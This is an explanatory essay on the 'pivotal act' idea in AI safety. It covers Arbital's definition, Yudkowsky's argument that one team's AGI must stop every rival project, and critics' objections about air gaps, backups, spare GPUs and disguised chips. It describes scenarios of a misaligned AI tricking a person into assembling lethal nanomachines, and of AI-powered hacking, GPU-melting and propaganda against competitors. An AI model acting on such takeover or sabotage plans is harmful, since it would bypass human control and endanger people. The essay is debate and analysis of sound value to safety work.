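# The "Pivotal Act" in AI Safety and the Objection That It Must Stop Every Rival

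## What a pivotal act is

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action that takes the world off a path to catastrophe from advanced AI. The main fear is a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is an AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level but pursues goals its makers did not intend. People who use the term usually picture one group building a powerful AI first, keeping it under control, and using it to stop every other company, state or group from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the idea and did the most to spread it. He has argued for many years that AGI will probably kill everyone unless somebody prevents it.

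The most obvious objection to a pivotal act is practical. If a single surviving project is enough to end the world, then stopping nine rivals out of ten still leaves one that can do it. Critics say real attacks always leave something behind, such as a backup in a safe, an offline computer, chips in a warehouse, or engineers who remember how they built their system. How strong the objection is depends on how "pivotal act" is defined, and people have defined it in quite different ways.

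### The Arbital definition

The term's official definition is in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a page that Yudkowsky and his circle wrote for a site of explanatory articles that has since closed. It defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky's circle expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable humans, to determine what happens to everything that life from Earth might ever reach. On that scale, an event can matter enormously to everyone now alive and still make no difference.

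The page also calls the phrase a "guarded term", meaning that readers are asked not to stretch it. The request is meant to prevent a pattern of argument in which someone claims that X is vital to humanity's survival, is shown that it probably isn't, and then falls back on saying that X is still "relevant" through some longer chain of causes. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety, and applicants would like to write papers they know they can finish, on self-driving lorries and unemployment, for example. An applicant who is challenged can reply that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may well hold, but the chain shows only that lorry drivers' jobs have some effect on the outcome, as nearly everything does.

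Arbital's test for such arguments is whether X is only one of many things that contribute to a large common pool of good things. Its more technical example is an AI locked up so tightly that it can only prove mathematical theorems chosen in advance. Such a machine would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). But many other things also advance mathematics, and the day after someone switched the machine on, the race to build AGI would continue as before. This verdict is provisional, since MIRI would move the machine to the top of its list if a reader thought of a clever use for it that did change the race.

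Until late 2021 the word "pivotal" covered disasters too. An AI that escaped control and took over the universe counted as a pivotal event, as did whatever might have prevented it. This caused confusion about how hard the easiest pivotal act is, since it is much harder if destroying the world doesn't count. The revised page keeps "pivotal" for good events, those "that decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". It calls the bad ones existential catastrophes and uses "astronomically significant events" for both. Under this definition, a pivotal act need not settle a win if it makes one much more likely.

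A comparison with a pack of cards is meant to show the boundary between pivotal acts and other events. The few aces stand for superintelligences, red for those that turn out well and black for those that turn out badly. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace or some other card that stops the game appears. Chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants are all non-aces. The comparison is a reply to people who had argued that general AI was nothing to worry about because customers want voice assistants and companies would build those instead. Dealing a non-ace leaves the aces in the pack, and likewise building voice assistants does not stop anyone from later building a superintelligence.

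In Arbital's card comparison, a joker that permanently kept any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good, since it would also rule out the red aces. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though the dealing went on. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and one that made the dealer 1% slower would not be significant at all. The comparison doesn't settle how to classify a card that made the dealer half as fast, and an attack that crippled some AI projects but missed others would have a similar effect. Arbital concedes that its categories are a makeshift, which would be unnecessary if there were solid numbers for how much each intervention raised the odds.

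The listed examples are more varied than the term's reputation suggests. One is enhancing human intelligence enough that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone unenhanced. The others involve a limited AGI that carries out set tasks for its operators. It might upload humans by scanning their brains and running them as software at speeds closer to an AI's. It might prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. Or it might build nanotechnology that gives the operators a direct route to one of the other items on the list.

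In Arbital's upload example, an AI copies fifty researchers into a computer and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that a century of thinking takes under four days. The uploads still have to solve the alignment problem, and they may fail. The copying itself is nevertheless the pivotal act, because it gives them time to check their results, where they would otherwise have been working against the clock at the same speed as everyone else.

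Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count as pivotal acts. Neither does an expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very clever. Two cases count as borderline: a widely used gene therapy that brings anyone up to an IQ of at least 120, and a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. The second is a slightly surprising borderline case, since such a government might do what people ask of a pivotal act, by means most of them would find easier to defend.

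The list also shows why Yudkowsky's circle wanted the concept. Making an AI that is perfectly safe but useless is trivial; a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it would meet that standard. The hard part is finding a task large enough to change humanity's prospects but narrow enough that an AI built only for that task would be much safer than one built to do everything.

### The narrower use

Most arguments about pivotal acts concern only one item on that list, the prevention of everyone else's AI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) described an argument he had heard from dozens of people, that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". By force he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The team might hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data,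 send out tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware, flood the media with machine-written campaigns to get the competitors shut down legally, or show what it could do and make threats. Critch, an AI safety researcher, opposes all this, mostly because of what the intention would do to the team and its neighbours. He was careful to write of pivotal acts "of the form" of a shutdown, which leaves room for other forms, but one commenter on the post moves straight from being able to take a pivotal act to having an AI "capable of destroying all competing AI projects", as though the two were the same.

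The meaning narrowed as the term spread. According to Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the Arbital page dates from 2015, but he began to hear people discuss the term only in 2020, and it spread quickly once MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, thinks that most people picked the term up "via context-clues" and never read the page. The entry *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's personal wiki is one record of this. Its definition is presented as a guess, and it leaves open whether the term means taking over the world or keeping others from doing so, and whether destroying the world counts.

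Raemon objects to a different loose usage, in which a pivotal act is anything that delays AGI "for a few years or decades". A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if some other project would secure the future within those six years. Raemon agreed, but added that the people he had in mind never had a second plan.

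Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, objected to readers who associate "pivotal act" with a dystopia in which someone releases an AGI to take over the world. He uses the term for anything that takes humanity out of danger and leaves it in a position to flourish. His examples include a global institution that regulates AI effectively, and even eating ten bananas in sixty seconds, if that somehow prevented misaligned AGI from ever appearing. Another is an article that spreads widely and explains alignment so clearly that its readers understand it well enough not to build a misaligned AGI by accident. Still, every pivotal act he knows of results in some powerful controlling structure, even if, as with the article, that structure is spread across many people's minds.

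Some readers would rather drop the term. One commenter under Raemon's post complained that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and pushes people to think up heroic deeds, when complex systems such as nuclear power plants owe most of their safety to many layers of modest precautions. Raemon replied that people who dislike the frame should not use it, but that it usefully makes people ask whether a set of helpful-sounding plans, added together, ever gets humanity out of danger. Under Mayer's article, another reader objected to the suggestion that safety must come from a single action. Mayer replied that any sequence of steps can have one name, so an act may consist of many small actions spread over a long time. That is logically fair, but it means the word "act" conveys very little, and the term then requires only that the plan as a whole succeed with very high probability.

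The completeness objection applies to the narrower use of the term, because an act that works by stopping others has to stop all of them. Enhancing human intelligence can succeed even if nobody finds a rival's backups, and so can uploading researchers. A commenter on Critch's follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gave thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers as a favoured example of a pivotal act other than the usual one of melting the world's AI chips. Acts like these could still fail if somebody else's AGI arrives before the enhanced or uploaded people have finished their work. The completeness objection might also return if those people decided to shut everyone else down.

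Nonviolent acts can also have strict requirements. Mayer's article attacks nobody, but when a reader pressed him, he said it would count as a pivotal act if everyone liable to build a misaligned AGI by accident, "now and in the future", took in its contents, and if none of them wanted to build one on purpose. Getting all of them to take it in is as strict a requirement as any hacker faces. Mayer thought the article might work even if some of them did want to build one, by raising enough support for effective regulation.

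Even a complete attack may fall short of the definition if it happens only once. The usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that melts every GPU in the world, which would destroy the chips that most large AI models train and run on. Commenters under both Mayer's article and Critch's first post pointed out that people would make more GPUs, so the melting would have to continue or something else would have to stop the factories. One of Critch's commenters added that the example was only ever meant to show how powerful an act would have to be.

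### What an attacker would have to reach

To permanently disable a rival's GPUs, an attacker has to physically break them or find a way to make them break themselves. The attacker has to do this to spare GPUs in storage as well as those in use.

The trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money, but copying the file is quick and cheap, and anyone with a copy and enough GPUs can run the model. Even a very large one fits on a few ordinary drives. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody keeps a list of who has done so. In its November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

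An offline backup is a copy of data on storage that is not connected to any network, such as a tape in a cupboard or a drive in a bank vault. Commands sent over the internet cannot erase it, so organisations keep such copies to recover if an intruder encrypts or deletes everything on their live systems.

An air gap isolates a whole computer or network, as the cupboard isolates the tape. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes an air-gapped machine as physically separate from other computers and unable to connect to them by cable or by radio. A 2022 email thread on network security rules, preserved in Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, includes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly" to an older definition that mentioned only physical connections. The definitions agree that data can still cross the gap if a person carries it by hand, typically on a USB drive. An attacker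 who cannot get in through the network can therefore still try to get in through that person.

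## Why proponents say every rival project must be stopped

Proponents of pivotal acts hold that the actor must stop every rival and keep them from starting again, even though it would be hard to disable just one company's chips and find every copy of its weights. Yudkowsky gave the fullest explanation in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Most of the list is about how hard alignment is, but a few points are about what other people will build in the meantime.

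### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

The argument depends on Yudkowsky's claim, near the top of the list, that one misaligned AI can kill everybody if it is intelligent enough. If he is right, one surviving project can do as much harm as ten. In his usual illustration, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines the size of bacteria. These spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a really powerful AI could do.

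From there the argument runs through points 4 to 7 and point 11 of the list, in six steps:

1. The chips that AGI needs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
2. The ability to build a dangerous AI therefore spreads. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
3. If all the leaders hold back, they only postpone the danger, because weaker and weaker actors, with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI.
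4. A system that is safe because it is weak does not stop any of these people from building a stronger one.
5. A system strong enough to stop them is dangerous to run, and its operators cannot learn to use it by failing over and over, so it has to work the first time.
6. Whoever has AGI must therefore use it, while only a few actors have it, for one very large act that prevents anyone else from building a misaligned one.

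Yudkowsky routinely asks people who propose some safe use of AI as an alternative to a pivotal act whether it would prevent Facebook AI Research, a laboratory at the company now called Meta, from destroying the world six months later. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one would not stop Facebook. He chose the laboratory because its leaders openly dismissed talk of AGI safety, but the argument does not depend on a developer having that attitude. If somebody did stop Facebook, he adds, an eager group of open-source programmers might destroy the world a year later.

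In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, debated the difficulty of alignment in online chats that MIRI later published. They also discussed how long the leaders in AGI would have. Yudkowsky described a best case in which people had already overcome many other social difficulties. Even then, he said, the period when only a very few actors had AGI would last between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if any of them turned up its intelligence.

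In his view, the problem is so hard because of this deadline and because nobody gets a second attempt. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would work out how to align an AGI, as they have worked out other difficult things. He also thinks that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. An act that stopped every rival would remove the deadline for whatever humanity built afterwards, but the people carrying out the act would still be working under both constraints.

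Yudkowsky considers the situation so desperate that he would accept an AGI that could perform a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the risk to below 5% with slightly more effort.

### Why he talks about burning all GPUs

Yudkowsky himself gave the GPU-melting example in the conversation with Ngo. He described self-replicating, molecule-sized machines that would be released into the open air to melt GPUs and do nothing else. He says he does not advocate this. The machines would have to find GPUs all over the Earth's surface without harming people or vital infrastructure, and aligning an AI well enough to build them would be needlessly difficult.

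He uses the example of burning all GPUs to indicate how powerful an act would need to be. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of what an actor would have to do to prevent somebody else from destroying the world. He admits that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest sufficient act, and he would have to recommend it. He also uses it to test proposals for aligning AI, by asking how a given method would align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many clever-sounding methods fail this test, either because the resulting system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that powerful would not be easy to align.

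Yudkowsky also has a political reason for using this example. He thinks every known pivotal act is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as fit for serious discussion. He therefore names an act he doesn't intend, so that he can truthfully say so to an outraged listener. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, which would be easier to align but just as unacceptable politically. Since he has not named it, nobody else can judge whether it is easier, or whether it would also require finding every rival's hidden equipment.

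### Why he denies that a weak act would do

Many people have hoped for a weak pivotal act, one that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that no such act exists and that there is no reason one should. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he gave the example of deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments and improve public debate. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook.

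One of his reasons is that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever wants to stop them. If a team could beat them with its existing abilities, it could do so today, without AGI. A team needs an AI only for plans that it couldn't have worked out for itself, and an AI that can supply such plans is not safe merely because it is weak.

He also does not think that a developer could build the useful ability and leave out the dangerous ones. Nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but cannot drive blue ones, because the two tasks are nearly the same. Training might make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. Similarly, an AI that can design machines to destroy chips has most of what it would need to design machines that kill people.

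Developers usually train an AI by letting it practice in a setting where it can fail enormous numbers of times without doing much harm. Nobody has the resources for a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and the attempts would be dangerous. Yudkowsky writes that "you don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs" because people will notice. Both the AI's skill and its alignment therefore have to carry over from safe training to a dangerous task it has never performed.

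Readers have challenged the denial in two ways. In a November 2021 discussion thread, one proposed launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth, and pointed out that a person of average intelligence could think of it. Another participant replied that if a workable pivotal act needed no superhuman intelligence, people would already be carrying it out. The proposer objected that the same reasoning would rule out every invention not yet made. That nobody has done something is weak evidence that nobody can, especially here, because a government might be able to destroy the factories but not want to. In that case the obstacle is political, and something other than a more intelligent AI could remove it.

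Ngo suggested, as a pivotal act, using AI to make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considers more dangerous than designing tiny machines. He added that anyone who could do it safely would be wiser to perform some less demanding act first. Ngo called this a crux of their disagreement. He expected that AIs could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals in it, and that such an AI could go well beyond human level before it would decide to take over.

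Yudkowsky conceded that a weak pivotal act might be possible if a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, would immediately save the world. He could imagine a fairly shallow system finding the proof by memorising a vast number of patterns and searching very deeply. He wasn't sure that this would work, but nothing in his understanding of intelligence ruled it out. However, he denied that alignment research is much like proving a theorem. His denial that weak pivotal acts exist therefore rests partly on a judgement about which tasks would save the world, and he would be wrong if a weak system could do one of those tasks.

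### Why a delay does not count

Proponents also think a short delay would not be enough. One reply to the proposal to bomb the chip factories was that it would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms until the surviving chips were enough. Yudkowsky then described something that would be pivotal, machines that melt all the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development indefinitely, "not just for a brief spasmodic costly delay". He imagines the suspension continuing until somebody unlocks it, presumably once people know how to build AGI safely.

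In a comment on Critch's first post, a sceptic objected that people could replace melted GPUs. One defender of pivotal acts agreed that melting the existing ones "would not actually be a pivotal act" without some way to prevent new ones. The defender suggested, among other things, machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are extremely hard to eradicate, but warned that this was not meant as a realistic plan. The sceptic expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

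A participant in the 2021 thread had raised a similar problem. Chip designers could study which features the machines looked for and disguise a new AI chip as something permitted. Another participant answered that the team might need to make further moves "to keep the table flipped", but that anyone with such an AI could make them. This answer is reasonable if the AI is enormously capable, as the premise assumes. It also means that the act includes permanently monitoring the chip industry while people try to evade it.

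*We should think about the pivotal act again* argues that if the actor forbids people to make GPUs without telling them why, they will rise up against the restriction, so a stable ban would require suppressing humanity forever. It treats this suppression as an unstated part of the plan from the start. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because the uprising depends on keeping people ignorant of the reason, and Yudkowsky's version allows the ban to end. Still, he has acknowledged the general problem. He says the difficulty of any pivotal act includes whatever the actor must do to prevent things from falling apart immediately afterwards.

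Some proponents argue that a pivotal act must be permanent because computing keeps getting cheaper. One of them, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a pivotal act fails if it "merely delays doom". This writer expects that cheaper chips and more efficient training methods will eventually let someone train a world-destroying AGI on an ordinary home computer. If so, there is no fixed list of rivals to stop, and an attacker who destroyed every AI project on the planet this year would miss the people who could afford to start one in ten years.

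Small risks also add up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that after an incomplete stop there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds a fatal AI. The chance of getting through ten years is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the chance of getting through fifty is about 8%. A stop that looks successful for a decade may therefore do little for humanity's long-term prospects, unless people use that decade to remove the danger in some other way.

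The person who proposed bombing the factories made that reply. If AI would otherwise kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay gives alignment researchers five to twenty times as long. Arbital's definition is also more lenient than the indefinite standard, as its upload example shows. Whether ten years is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. By 2023, Yudkowsky had turned to calling for a worldwide halt. His *Time* article that year, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its abilities at the time. He thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. By that estimate, a ten-year delay ends about twenty years too early. Since nobody can know the true figure beforehand, it is natural for him to ask for a suspension with no fixed end.

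### How much each premise matters

People can roughly check how chips and algorithms spread, and open-weight models lag the leading closed ones only briefly, which fits Yudkowsky's picture. But his figure of five more actors within two years is a guess, and he gives no calculation for it. The argument also depends on the ability to build AGI spreading at a moderate speed. If only three or four companies could ever afford the machinery for AGI, the rivals would be easy to identify, and governments might control them without a pivotal act. If the ability spread within weeks, the leader would have no time to act.

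The claim in the numbered steps that restraint only delays the danger is less certain than it looks, because Yudkowsky allows an exception. He says restraint would lift the deadline if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He considered this hopeless in 2022, but that is a political forecast, and someone could dispute it while accepting the rest of the argument. They would then conclude that someone must bring about the halt. That could be one team using an AI, or many institutions working together, as Critch proposes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

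The claim that no weak pivotal act exists would be false if some level of AI ability were enough for superhuman alignment research but not enough to overpower anyone. A reader of the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky argued that such a range probably exists, but allowed that it might be so narrow that AI would pass through it very quickly. Such a range would change what the leading team should work on, but it would not make rivals harmless, because a careless developer could ignore a solution to alignment as easily as a warning. Everyone would use the solution only if it were cheap enough or compulsory.

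Yudkowsky's point about failed tries is most convincing for a spectacular act. People would certainly notice an attempt to melt the world's GPUs, but they might not notice, or correctly explain, a quiet failure inside one rival's network. Other alignment researchers have complained more generally that his focus on the first critical try plays down how much people learn from non-critical ones. If an actor could fail without serious consequences and try again, no single attack would have to reach every rival. The actor would only have to stop each rival before that rival finished.

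None of these premises explains why a single remaining rival would matter as much as Yudkowsky says. For that he needs the claim that one misaligned AI is fatal, which is the hardest premise to test because nobody has seen an AI of the kind he describes. One critic expects governments and large companies to keep a sizeable lead over everyone else, and to use their stronger AIs to contain a weaker one by denying it resources and exposing its plans. Another thinks the idea of a pivotal act assumes a future in which technology greatly favours attackers over defenders. Yudkowsky's reply is contained in his description of how people would lose, in which everybody falls over dead within the same second, before the defenders can use their lead.

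The value of stopping most rivals but not all depends heavily on how likely each one is to end the world. Suppose ten rivals remain and their risks are independent. If each has a 90% chance of ending the world, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is practically nil, and stopping nine raises it only to 10%. If each has a 5% chance, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten, and stopping nine raises it to 95%. These numbers are invented, and real rivals would not be independent, since they copy each other's methods and might all succeed or all fail at alignment together. But Yudkowsky's estimates are close to the first case, and his insistence on stopping everyone follows from them much more directly than from any argument about chips.

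## The objection that no attack could reach every rival

If one surviving project can end the world, a pivotal act that works by force has to stop every project, and critics doubt that any known kind of attack could. The fullest statement of this doubt is a comment under Critch's first post, from 2022, by an engineer who had worked on systems that combine hardware and software. The engineer was surprised that readers who are quick to doubt that regulation can work had not been equally doubtful about pivotal acts.

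The engineer goes through the acts that Critch and his commenters had mentioned and looks for rivals or equipment that each act would miss. An act fails if it would not "reliably eliminate 100% of adversaries". This test favours the critic, who needs only one exception for each act, but proponents had set that standard themselves. The second half of the comment raises a separate objection about how long it takes to build new machines.

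### Media campaigns and threats

Media campaigns and threats, two of the methods on Critch's list, do not require breaking into anything. The engineer finds it hard to imagine a media campaign in the United States ending AI research sponsored by another state, such as China. The engineer compares this with the attempt to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. Another commenter had already pointed out that governments still had not banned gain-of-function research, even though its dangers are much easier to understand than those of AI.

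One defender of pivotal acts gave AI-written propaganda as an example, though not as a realistic plan, of an act that need not anger governments or require fighting an army. A sceptic replied that a team with propaganda that good would in effect have become the world's government. The engineer's objection does not rule out persuasion on that scale, but it does mean the campaign has to work in every country with a serious AI project, including any where the government controls the press and pays the researchers.

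As for threats, the engineer replies that states and companies do not generally negotiate with terrorists. For a threat to work, the team would have to convince its targets that it could carry out the threat, and it would have to be safe from a pre-emptive strike while making it. Depending on where the team is and what it has threatened, a government might respond by sending police with a search warrant or by firing a missile.

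These conditions conflict, because a demonstration impressive enough to convince a foreign government also gives it a reason to strike first. They matter less if the team already has something like Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines. He remarked that if an AI could build machines that safely found and melted GPUs all over the Earth, making them melt other things, or showing that they could, would probably not be much harder. But the threat would then require the same capability as the attack, so it would be no easier to arrange than the attack.

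The engineer does not discuss one advantage of a successful threat. A rival that truly gave in would hand over its own backups and spare chips, so the team would not have to find them. But the team would still have to check that the rival had handed over everything, and a government that wanted to keep one hidden project could lie.

### Why a cyberattack would leave survivors

Another commenter had suggested that an AI might spend a month finding a few bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, and TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models. It might then produce "basically the next stuxnet" and destroy all the competing projects. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. The engineer assumes for the sake of argument that a suitable bug exists and asks what would happen next.

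**Isolated networks.** The attacker has to get the program onto the rival's machines. The Iranian network probably had an air gap, so somebody would have had to carry the worm inside, either knowingly or after being tricked. A careful organisation can make even that difficult. The engineer means that it can set up its computers to refuse USB drives or make the ports physically inaccessible, rather than just putting up a notice forbidding the drives.

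This obstacle applies to military or intelligence projects whose owners expected an attack, but probably not to most commercial AI companies, which serve their customers over the internet. There may be very few such projects, but the attacker would have to stop them too.

A program needs time to spread, and the engineer considers three ways to time the damage. If it acts as soon as it arrives, the first victims raise the alarm while it is still spreading, and everyone else disconnects. If it waits for an outside command, some copies may never receive it, and the machines they are on survive. If it waits for an event on the machine, such as heavy GPU use, it goes off at different times in different places, and people whose GPUs melted after running a neural network soon ask about it online while other copies are still waiting.

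An early warning does lasting harm to the attacker's plan. A company that disconnects its data centre can't serve customers, but it can still train a model on the machines inside. Rivals that were easy to reach before the warning therefore have air gaps within a day of it, and the attacker faces the first obstacle everywhere.

Linux, Windows and macOS each come in many versions, and a flaw in one may not exist in another. The engineer expects the attacker to need hundreds of exploits, or working methods of using particular flaws, and to coordinate them so that none gives the others away. Attacks on particular software libraries would add to that number. Some rivals also use private code, or modified copies of public code, that the attacker may never have seen. Stuxnet's makers had one target and knew exactly what hardware and software it ran, yet by the engineer's estimate the worm destroyed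 only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges.

The figure of hundreds is probably too high if the targets are large AI projects rather than all the world's computers. Big AI data centres are much more alike than home and office computers, since most run Linux on chips from a few makers. Variety is also the obstacle that a more capable AI would most obviously help overcome, because many copies of it could quickly search many versions of a program for flaws. Enough effort can overcome variety, whereas an air gap may leave no way in at all.

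Stuxnet could destroy centrifuges because a centrifuge is a large machine that spins about a thousand times a second and shakes itself apart if driven beyond its design limits. A chip has no comparable weakness. Software has occasionally ruined graphics cards, and the engineer mentions *New World*, an online game from Amazon that reportedly did so, but the cause was a hardware fault in less than 1% of one manufacturer's cards of one model. An attacker would need another method for the rest of those cards, and more methods for other models and manufacturers. The engineer thinks an attack that can't physically break the hardware is "just a minor speed bump", because the owners can remove the malicious program and carry on.

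Even if the attacker could destroy every GPU in every running computer, the spare computers and components that companies keep in storage would survive, because software cannot damage hardware that nobody has plugged in.

This is the engineer's strongest point, because a flaw in an operating system can't give an attacker access to hardware that is still in its box, however clever the attacker or careless the defender. But a stock of spare parts could not replace a data centre. A company with a few hundred spare GPUs could not train a leading model on them in any reasonable time, though it could probably run one it had already trained.

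**Backups.** The same reasoning applies to an attack on data. Companies routinely keep offline or off-site backups in case criminals use ransomware to encrypt their files and demand payment. An AI developer that prepares for ordinary crime in this way could also be ready for a pivotal act that erases files, even if it never foresaw one.

*Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?*, a short forum post, makes nearly the opposite claim. It proposes to "disable all GPUs globally" with a virus like Stuxnet that would copy itself widely. Because the virus couldn't make worse weapons, the post presents it as a pivotal act that doesn't need superhuman AI. It also asks whether there are good reasons why people in AI safety so rarely discuss such ideas.

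The engineer's list includes several obstacles. The post does not explain how the virus would enter isolated networks, physically ruin chips or deal with the ones in storage. However, its goal is more modest than Yudkowsky's, since a significant delay would be enough. A virus that missed a tenth of the world's GPUs might achieve that if it could destroy the rest.

### Why stories of hacked companies are not enough

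People who think a cyberattack could work often point out that even large, rich companies have been hacked. The engineer answers that such anecdotes prove nothing here, because the attacker has to succeed against every adversary. The fact that any one company can be hacked doesn't imply that all of them can be hacked at once. Similarly, a burglar who could break into any house on a street on a night of his choosing might not be able to rob every house in one night without waking anybody.

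The stories are also a poor sample. Intruders usually choose targets they have some hope of entering, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Many famous breaches were thefts in which the intruder copied data and left the original in place. Copying a company's model weights doesn't stop the company from using them, and it creates another copy that anyone trying to stop every rival would have to find.

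The engineer goes slightly too far, though. A long record of break-ins at well-defended companies does make it more likely that an attacker could break into any particular rival, which a successful pivotal act by hacking would require. But the stories provide very little evidence about the rest of the plan.

In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant called the absence of any past pivotal act a very weak argument against a future one, since AGI would be new in world history, with its own causes and effects. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from Stuxnet's modest results, but it doesn't address the problem of spare GPUs, which comes from how software works rather than from what attackers have managed so far.

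### Other chips and disguised chips

Yudkowsky's preferred illustration, tiny machines that roam the Earth melting GPUs, avoids many of these problems because the machines could melt a GPU in a warehouse as easily as one in a computer. Participants in the 2021 thread, where someone had proposed bombing the chip factories, asked what would happen if the machines did find every GPU.

One participant answered that ordinary processors, or CPUs, can do a lot of the same work. This participant remembered a paper from about five years earlier in which a large group of CPUs had performed competitively with the GPUs of the time, but was not sure which of two papers it was. One of the two came from researchers at Intel, which sells CPUs, and the participant warned that they presumably had a significant bias. This is weak evidence about today's leading models, which developers train on chips designed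 for the purpose. But CPUs could still be a substitute even if they are slower than GPUs. If the suspension is supposed to last until somebody solves alignment, people may have decades to make CPUs work.

The same participant expected designers to disguise new AI chips, and thought that an attack able to withstand this response might have to eliminate many more of the chips now in use. The participant described a curve running from destroying no computers, which would not slow AGI development at all, to destroying every computer, which would suspend it indefinitely. Along the curve, each further computer destroyed slows AGI a little more and does a little more damage to the economy, which relies on computers to organise supply chains and much else.

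The curve implies a problem missing from the engineer's list, which is that the attacker becomes surer of stopping every rival by destroying more of the equipment that everyone else depends on. Yudkowsky wanted his imaginary machines to spare vital infrastructure, but a narrow attack leaves substitutes behind. An attack broad enough to remove them may do so much harm that few people would call it a rescue.

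Another participant asked how the machines would recognise a computer. Even if they destroyed anything capable of more than 10^15 calculations per second, people could still connect many slower computers and share the work among them. SETI@home did this with volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. The participant thought it would be relatively straightforward to cause a catastrophe that set civilisation back a generation, but much harder to destroy some computers and leave the others alone.

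Yudkowsky's rule against networked GPUs restricts the connections between chips, so it deals with shared work better than a limit on speed does. But it does not cover networks of CPUs, and the machines would still have to distinguish a forbidden network of GPUs from home computers that happen to be online.

### Whether the actor could strike again

The reply to the worry about disguised chips was that a team with such an AI could act again, and this reply also covers the other evasions. The team could limit CPUs too if people turned to them, and if designers disguised a chip, the team could study it and update the machines. On this view the engineer's test is wrong, because a team that misses a tenth of its targets on the first day can go after them on the second.

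The reply deals with most of the hardware obstacles. Spare GPUs are a problem for a software attack, but machines that melt chips could wait until someone unpacks them. The timing dilemma also becomes much less serious, because a warning is of little use to a rival that has nowhere to hide. Offline backups on tape would survive, but their owners would need working chips to use them.

The reply works only for an actor with that kind of power, so it does not apply to the virus that *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* proposes. After the first strike, the surviving rivals would disconnect their machines, repair the flaws and restore their data. A second strike would need new flaws and a way into the disconnected networks. A team of skilled hackers with no powerful AI would still face every obstacle on the engineer's list, and several of them would get worse with each attempt.

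The engineer would also object that the reply assumes its conclusion. The comment calls the tiny machines and other proposals "wizardry" because they depend on inventions that nobody knows how to build. Its second half argues that great intelligence would not make those inventions quick to build. If that is right, no actor will yet be able to keep striking when the first strike is due.

### Whether the actor is a state

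A reader complained that the engineer had posted the comment in the wrong place. The engineer had replied to Yudkowsky, who was answering Critch's suggestion that humanity as a whole should develop ways to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency. The reader thought the comment was almost entirely about why a group cannot hide its activities from its own government, which would be irrelevant if the group were a government or had the backing of one.

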